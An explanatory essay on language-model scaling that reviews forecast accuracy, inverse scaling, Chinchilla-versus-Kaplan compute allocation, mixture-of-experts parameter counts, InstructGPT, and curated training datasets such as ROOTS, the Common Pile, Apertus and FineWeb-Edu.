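Todd scored a later set of forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had again been too cautious. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December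 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

Todd attributes the forecasters' mistake partly to a change of pace. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so his forecast fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. That trend began around the time reasoning models appeared, while the best models' training compute was growing slowly, so the forecasters' mistake isn't straightforward evidence for the scaling bet.

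Some bold forecasters also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised their estimate to about 75% in July. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader assessed a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, judging 19 of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely right and seven completely wrong. Five of those seven were for 2024. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026.

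### When does size make a model worse?

The scaling laws describe an average, and a larger model can still do worse on a particular task. The best-known early example was *TruthfulQA* (2021), in which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked questions that people often answer with popular myths. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the myths better. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for more tasks on which larger models do worse, and found eleven. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads how a bet turned out and then has to say whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by the result.

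Several of these trends reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, which had about five times more training compute than the largest model in the contest. As models grew, performance first fell and then rose on six of the tasks, and it was still falling on four. They argue that each task contains an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized ones do the misleading one, and only large ones can ignore it. GPT-4 then reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect as well. A decline across small models is therefore weak evidence that a larger model will also do worse, though the four tasks still in decline show that recovery isn't guaranteed.

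In a newer example, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,099 research proposals drawn from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and asked whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. Reviewers' scores determined the correct answers. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 35-billion-parameter model approved 92.8% of sound proposals, up from 71.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model, but it rejected 19.2% of weak ones, down from 31.0%.

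This looks like inverse scaling mainly because the larger model is readier to say yes. The average of the two rates, which would be 50% for random guessing, rises from 51.4% to 56.0%, so the larger model is slightly better at telling good plans from bad ones, though neither is useful as a reviewer. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 leading models in the main test, rejected 64.6% of the weak proposals and approved 74.6% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told it to be strict, it rejected everything. They acknowledge that they examined the effect of size in only one model family, and that the reviewers had seen the finished papers, including results that the models weren't given. Their finding shows that a 17-fold increase in parameters can bring little improvement on a task that matters for research, but it doesn't show that scale harms judgement.

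### Are the returns too small to continue?

Kaplan and colleagues' exponents were small from the start, and Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that this makes the approach unsustainable. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. They explain the small exponents using earlier theory, in which the exponent is roughly 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways the data can vary. Language has a large d (they suggest about 100), so a model needs far more examples to cover the possibilities.

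The usual objection is that nobody should expect to halve the loss, because some of it is the real unpredictability of text. With a floor L₀ under the curve, the formula becomes

$$L(N) = L_0 + (L_1 - L_0) \times N^{-\alpha}$$

where L₁ is the loss at the smallest size. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor and got exponents of about one third, much larger than 0.1. Succi and colleagues reply that this rescues nothing. As a model approaches the floor, its total loss falls more and more slowly, so in practice the small exponent returns.

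That is true of the total loss, but the right measure is the avoidable error, the part of the loss above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 1.9. With an exponent of one third, eight times as many parameters and eight times as many tokens would bring the loss down to about 1.8. The total would fall by only 5%, but the avoidable error would halve. This would take 64 times the compute, which is expensive but not absurd. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about two and a half years, or about a year and a half if efficiency also triples each year. The calculation doesn't show whether the improvement is worth the electricity. The physicists' worry about energy is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on their argument about exponents.

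Two researchers made the case less mathematically in 2025. Sara Hooker, who had led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that training compute no longer reliably predicted performance, since smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of GPT-3's developers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that the years since 2020 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI by itself.

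The success of reasoning models fits Sutskever's view fairly well, since they needed a new training method. But he didn't think research could now manage with little compute, and companies haven't acted as if it could. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Models' abilities also improved greatly in the year after his remarks. Again, only the companies know whether this was because of new ideas or larger runs.

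### How did Branwen's forecasts turn out?

Branwen predicted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that larger runs would keep producing more capable models, and this central forecast has held up for six years. Developers did go to 100 and then 1,000 times GPT-3, if those multiples refer to compute. His forecast about benchmarks did less well at first. He had expected models to master WinoGrande, the pronoun test, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, only 2.4 points above the best earlier result and still below the human level of about 94%. Because GPT-4's size is secret, its score doesn't clearly show that the forecast was wrong.

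He made a longer list of predictions for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022, and later added bracketed comments on how they had turned out. Any of his verdicts in the table come from those comments.

| Forecast in May 2022 | Result |
|---|---|
| Models would gain a lot from writing out their reasoning and training on their own best answers | Right; he was describing much of what became reasoning models |
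| Theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement | Right, though the biggest results came in 2026 |
| Dense models would stop growing at PaLM's 540 billion parameters | Unclear; Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, but other companies keep their sizes secret |
| Neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data | "Largely true", in his view |
| The largest image models would resist deliberately misleading pictures without special research | "Not yet proven", and he says researchers abandoned the question |
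| Self-driving cars would make no major progress | Wrong; by May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week |
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong; he calls it "the most important wrong prediction" |

The forecasts about what models would be able to do were mostly more accurate than those about what companies would do. In 2020 Branwen thought an arms race was unlikely because so few executives believed in scaling. He was right that GPT-3 wouldn't change their minds quickly. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity caused what he calls a "Sputnik moment". Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and directed them to build a competitor. According to Branwen, this also ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for games, robots and conversation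 that he had expected to be scaled up next.

He doesn't feel bad about this mistake, because he thinks nobody could have predicted such a moment, and even OpenAI was surprised. That is fair for the date and the cause, but Andy Jones had feared such a race in July 2020. Jones thought it might start within months, but it started two and a half years later, triggered by a chat interface.

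## Was parameter count the wrong thing to scale?

For about two years after GPT-3, developers scaled models mainly by adding parameters. In March 2022, a team at DeepMind found that this was a poor use of compute, because a smaller model trained on more text reaches a lower loss for the same number of operations. The team's example was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

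### Three ways to split a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters (N) and tokens (D), and they estimated the answer in three ways:

1. They took a set of model sizes, trained each size for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
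2. They chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. A very small model can't make use of all the text it reads, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has read enough. The loss therefore forms a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the inherent unpredictability of text, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text.

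In all three methods, the best parameter count grows as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times more compute should go toward training a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times more text.

For Gopher's budget, the three methods recommended 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On 62 BIG-Bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular myths, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5% when neither was given examples, so size alone doesn't explain why large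 models repeated such myths.

The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind also changed the mixture of text, the method of splitting it into tokens, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). These were also the only two comparable runs at that scale.

### Why did Kaplan and colleagues get a different answer?

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, which makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length.

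This turned out to be a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected one suspected cause after another. These are their exponents for parameters on one of two datasets:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
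| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size instead | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token, and it accounts for most of the computation in the smallest models. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, that was longer than the ideal length of the whole training run.

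*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers and makes up a large share of a small model's parameters. When Pearce and Song applied DeepMind's formula to models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left out the same table, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations overlap, and they differ partly because they start from different exponents, since Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73. Under both explanations, mistakes that mattered in tiny models helped determine the size of models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

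Chinchilla's analysis had faults too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the third method's fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while a proper fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 under all three.

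Other work casts doubt on the exact number. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the same data with exponents fixed in advance and gets about 36 tokens per parameter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the second method is biased because the valley isn't quite the shape it assumes. On Meta's data for Llama 3, the method overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%. But that error would waste only 6.5% of the compute, since the bottom of the valley is fairly flat. The finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate has held up much better than any particular ratio.

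### GPT-3's compute, spent differently

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the compute rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². For GPT-3's budget this gives

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 51 \text{ billion}, \quad D = 20N \approx 1 \text{ trillion}$$

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. (At 36 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 38 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.) To justify GPT-3's size, OpenAI would have needed roughly 4 trillion tokens and more than ten times the compute.

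The formula as Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it gives an idea of what the mistake cost:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

| Model | Too few parameters | Too little text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| 51 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |

Although the difference is only 0.017, the same formula implies that a well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute. This estimate is rough because DeepMind fitted the formula's constants to fairly small models trained on its own text.

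The same calculation for Gopher and Chinchilla predicts losses about 1.3% apart, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Nostalgebraist had doubted that a slightly lower loss would make a model noticeably better at anything. The lower loss does seem to have made Chinchilla noticeably better, although its other differences from Gopher may have helped.

### More text, not less

The critics were right that the race for parameters was wasteful, but they gave different reasons, and the remedy was close to the opposite of their advice. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, whereas Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as much text as GPT-3. A person who would need 7,000 years to read GPT-3's training tokens would need about 33,000 years to read Chinchilla's.

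Hoffmann and colleagues shared some of the critics' concerns. They suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was good, and warned that trillions of tokens from the web would contain more private information and abuse, which made it more important to inspect the data. But they still favored growth, as long as the data was handled with this care.

The result disproved the advice about how to spend compute, but not the scaling hypothesis's main claim. Chinchilla performed better with the same number of operations, and its formula still predicts that larger runs do better. The result also made the supply of text a much tighter constraint. Branwen had expected models to beat many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a dense model of that size should train on about 216 trillion tokens and use 1.3 × 10^28 operations. That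 is about 26 times the number of operations estimated for Grok 4.

### Why train a small model for so long?

Chinchilla's ratio minimises the compute used in training but does not account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a popular model can soon use more compute in service than it did in training.

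Under the corrected formula, a model half the size of the 51-billion-parameter model above could reach the same loss with about 2.7 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 29% more compute, but serving each token afterwards would take half as much. After serving about 1.8 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have used less compute overall.

Meta made this case with *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which reported that its 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, including MMLU, where it scored 46.9% against 43.9%. The model was trained on a trillion tokens with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The extra text can't be the whole explanation, because the formula predicts a slightly higher loss for LLaMA-13B than for GPT-3. Better data and design presumably made up the difference.

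Developers have since gone much further. A current example is the smaller of two Japanese models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which has 8.6 billion parameters and read about 10.5 trillion tokens. The compute figures here come from the 6ND rule:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
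| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 0.8 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 0.8 × 10^23 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,220 | 5.4 × 10^23 |

A small model in 2026 can still take a lot of compute to train. LLM-jp-4 8B has a thirty-third of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute to train.

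*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train small models for longer. When users let a model attempt a problem many times, a smaller one can make more attempts for the same money. Czech and colleagues note, however, that developers still often train the largest models near the compute-optimal point, and Llama 3 405B was trained on only about 39 tokens per parameter.

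### How many parameters does a token use?

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were unusual when Google built Switch-C but are now the usual design for large models that anyone can download. Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, was an early success. Each of its layers has eight experts, and a router picks two of them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral matches the dense Llama 2 70B while using about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model.

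| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 50 billion (estimate) | 2% |

Kimi K3's active parameter count is uncertain. Moonshot AI, its Chinese developer, said that 16 of 896 experts handle each token but didn't publish the number of active parameters. The figure of 50 billion is an outside estimate in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. An AI-written blog post, Hermes (2026), *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*, gives about 104 billion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a November version with the same total. By either estimate, a model with 16 times GPT-3's parameters does less computation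 per token than GPT-3 did.

The idle parameters seem to be most useful for storing facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two models from the same developer, finds that the larger one does significantly better on tests of knowledge, and attributes the gap to parameter count. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 models of known size about 1,400 facts, many of them obscure, and found that the share of right answers rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count.

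Extra experts also make training more efficient. The forum discussion *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a model activating one parameter in eight performs like a dense model trained with about three times as much compute, and one activating one in thirty like a dense model trained with about six times as much. If that's roughly right, developers have good reason to keep adding parameters that most tokens never use. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a Korean team, describes doing this by raising the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameter count at 33 billion.

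### Did frontier models shrink?

Frontier models probably did get smaller for a while. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated for Epoch AI that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. He based this on speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. He warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

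Erdil's main explanation was that demand had surged after ChatGPT, which made it more important to serve models cheaply than to train them cheaply. Developers had also adopted Chinchilla's ratio, learned to distil large models into small ones, and begun to let models reason at length, which is slow and expensive with a large model. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4.

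Among models with published sizes, total parameter counts are clearly rising again. In late 2024 Erdil ranked two dense models, with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, as the best downloadable models. Kimi K3 is the first downloadable model larger than the original GPT-4, as scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Active parameter counts haven't risen in the same way. All the 2026 models in the table use fewer parameters per token than those two dense models did, unless the higher estimate for Kimi is right.

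The sizes of the closed models are unknown. A commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines, takeoff, alignment and China* assumes that the largest model of 2026 has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* cites a 2026 slide, shown by Nvidia's chief executive, that lists a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters, as a sign that OpenAI's models are smaller than people think. Neither comment is good evidence, so Erdil's forecast remains unchecked for the companies he was writing about.

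Branwen's forecast is easier to score. He wrote in 2020 that models with trillions of parameters would be feasible and useful, on budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on a broad index of useful tasks when it came out. His budget estimate looks right too. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* that Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model on 4,000 Nvidia chips in roughly two months. That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, or $17 million to $29 million at $3 to $5 an hour, excluding experiments and salaries.

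So the forecast was right as written, but for mixture-of-experts models, which Branwen didn't think much of. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he called earlier ones "parlor tricks" whose parameter counts were unimpressive, though he later added that the designs of 2025 were hardly recognisable as the same thing. None of the leading models with a published size is a dense model with a trillion parameters. Developers could probably build one, since a training run the size of Grok 4's could train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio, but it would be expensive to use.

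### The small model that people preferred to GPT-3

Chinchilla's lesson was about predicting text cheaply. In the same month, OpenAI showed that a model could become far more useful with hardly any more pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT. They started with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors to help train them:

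1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the models on these.
2. The contractors ranked several of the models' answers to each prompt from best to worst. OpenAI trained a separate 6-billion-parameter "reward model" to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language models to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Raters then compared answers to new prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The full-sized InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Its extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

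This strongly supports the critics' belief that other methods deserved more effort, at least if the aim is a model people like using. It is weaker evidence that size didn't matter. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to answer requests, so comparing the models' answers to requests put it at a disadvantage. The small InstructGPT also relied on GPT-3-style pretraining and on a reward model several times its size, and raters preferred the larger InstructGPT models to the small one.

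The raters were also a narrow group. OpenAI selected and instructed them, and over 96% of the training prompts were in English. Any two raters agreed only about 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned their trainers' tastes. But people can prefer a model's answers even if it has no more knowledge than before. The feedback training lowered scores on some tests of reading and translation. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text back in, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on several of the tests.

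## Can small models trained on curated data match large ones?

InstructGPT's developers added a little well-chosen text after pretraining, whereas the critics had wanted the pretraining text itself to be chosen with care. Developers have since tried this in three ways. Some asked people to pick and document the sources, some used a program to score web pages and keep the best, and some had one language model write training text for another. Picking sources by hand is closest to what Bender and colleagues recommended, but automatic filters and machine-written text have raised test scores more.

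### Sources chosen by people

BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, came closest to carrying out the critics' programme at GPT-3's size. Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who helped write the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, worked on its training text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Volunteers who knew the languages nominated sources and recorded where each came from, and these sources make up 62% of the text. The other 38% comes from OSCAR, a web crawl, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering it in each language.

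In 2022 BigScience used ROOTS to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. Its developers published the model and estimated its carbon emissions, but its scores were mediocre. In HELM, a large comparison by Stanford researchers, BLOOM got about 30% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 got 42%. OPT, a Meta model of the same size trained on mostly English text without such a catalogue, got 32%, so careful sourcing probably wasn't the reason for BLOOM's low score. Only about 30% of ROOTS is in English, the language of the exam, and BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter, the same low ratio that had made GPT-3 inefficient.

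BLOOM showed that a large group of people could choose and document the training text for one of the largest language models in the world. Because of its size, it could not show whether better text lets a small model replace a large one.

### Text with an open licence

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) were stricter, using only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. They gathered 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. Web pages often carry a licence that applies only to a picture, so they checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand. They also picked over 2,000 YouTube channels for transcription and left out text written by language models. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion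 tokens.

To measure the quality of this text, they trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of eight collections and averaged the scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. These are the results for seven of them:

| Training text | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| KL3M | openly licensed, mostly government documents | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | mostly openly licensed | 37.3 |
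| Common Corpus | mostly openly licensed, many languages | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 22 sources, partly unlicensed | 39.6 |
| Common Pile, filtered and remixed | openly licensed | 40.8 |
| OSCAR | lightly filtered web text | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | heavily filtered web text | 43.7 |

Kandpal and colleagues' hand-checked collection performed about as well as lightly filtered web text and worse than well-filtered web text. It fell behind mainly on common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, FineWeb led by 48.2 to 39.9. On the exam questions in MMLU and ARC, the openly licensed text did as well or slightly better. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their collection has too little writing about hobbies, sports and personal life. Scientists and governments publish under open licences far more often than people who write about these subjects. Choosing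 text by licence therefore introduces its own bias, as following links from Reddit did.

The team also trained two larger models, both with 7 billion parameters. The first, Comma v0.1-1T, used a trillion tokens and averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, against 53.4 for Meta's first LLaMA model of the same size, trained on as much text. The second used two trillion and averaged 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2. Developers training at this scale therefore no longer needed unlicensed text. To reach two trillion tokens, however, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3. That much openly licensed English text doesn't exist yet, although about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

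People also disagree about what counts as open. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) excludes text under "share-alike" licences, such as Wikipedia's, because they might require the developer to release the model on the same terms. The Common Pile accepts such text, and smaller projects have built on it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. TinyComma beat the other openly trained models of its size but not the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.

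### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss project, is the largest effort to combine documentation with scale. Its models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data is not in English. The developers removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web too. They published the scripts that rebuild the training data and changed the training objective to make the models less likely to repeat passages word for word.

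Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, after the small model had trained on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other downloadable models, all answering without a long chain of reasoning first. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Parameters | Training data published | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
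| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | yes | 67.1 | 77.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | yes | 70.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | no | 72.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | no | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | no | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | no | 90.5 | 96.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32 billion | yes | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | yes | 76.5 | 64.0 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | yes | 88.1 | 85.8 |
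| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | no | 87.6 | 75.0 |

The small Apertus model is competitive with other models that publish their data, and it followed precise instructions better than any other model its size, including Qwen. But the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 beats the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on both tests in the table. Among 2026 models, the training method can evidently matter more than an eightfold difference in size.

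Publishing the data can't be the whole reason Apertus lags, since K2-V2 publishes its data too and scores about as well as Llama 3.3. Respecting website owners' wishes doesn't seem to hurt performance much either. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the pages that owners wanted excluded. General knowledge hardly changed, though leaving out major publishers weakened biomedical knowledge. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attributed the first version of Apertus's weakness in mathematics and code to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most rival models had gone through. Version 1.5 added it and improved a good deal.

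Apertus ought to do best in languages other than English. Xu and colleagues write that the small model trails Qwen3.5 by 13 points on English knowledge but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. Their own scores show a larger gap. Across the 12 tests in that comparison, Apertus averages 55.9 and Qwen 61.8, and on a translated version of MMLU the difference is 15 points. Some users still prefer Apertus for translation. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it for administrative documents because its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and needs strong data protection (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

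Apertus was trained on 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3, so its dataset was not small. Its developers documented the data's sources, filters and licences, which satisfies only the looser reading of the critics' rule about documentation budgets.

### How does a program pick good web pages?

Nobody can sort trillions of tokens by hand, so most developers train a small classifier to do it. FineWeb-Edu is a well-documented example, from Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) in *The FineWeb Datasets*:

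1. Llama 3 70B, a large language model, read about 450,000 web pages and gave each a mark from 0 to 5 for its value in teaching school pupils.
2. The researchers turned each page into a list of numbers that summarises its content. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the mark from those numbers, as Chen and Varoquaux (2024) explain in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*.
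3. They ran this much cheaper program on the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and discarded every page with a predicted mark below 3. About 1.3 trillion tokens remained.

Then they trained two identical models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on 350 billion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of ordinary FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model and compute were the same, so the difference came from the text.

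Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of experiment into a competition, *DataComp-LM*. Everyone starts from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text and uses the same training code, so entrants can improve only the choice of text. The organisers' best filter was simple. It used the words and short phrases on a page to estimate how likely the page was to belong with a set of good examples, and most of its success came from the choice of those examples. In the following runs, each model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens from the tenth of pages that its filter ranked highest. The score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0.

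| Examples of good text given to the filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Roughly the reference texts OpenAI used for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |

With this filter and a longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute.

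These results are among the clearest evidence for the critics' view that the choice of text deserves attention, but they also complicate the critics' case. The organisers asked 16 AI students and professors to judge about 500 pages, and the filters that agreed best with them didn't produce the best models. The filters also depended on larger models, since most of the "answers to instructions" came from GPT-4 and the scores behind FineWeb-Edu came from Llama. And they needed a very large pool of text to choose from. The final DataComp-LM dataset keeps less than 2% of the original 240 trillion tokens, which is still nearly 4 trillion.

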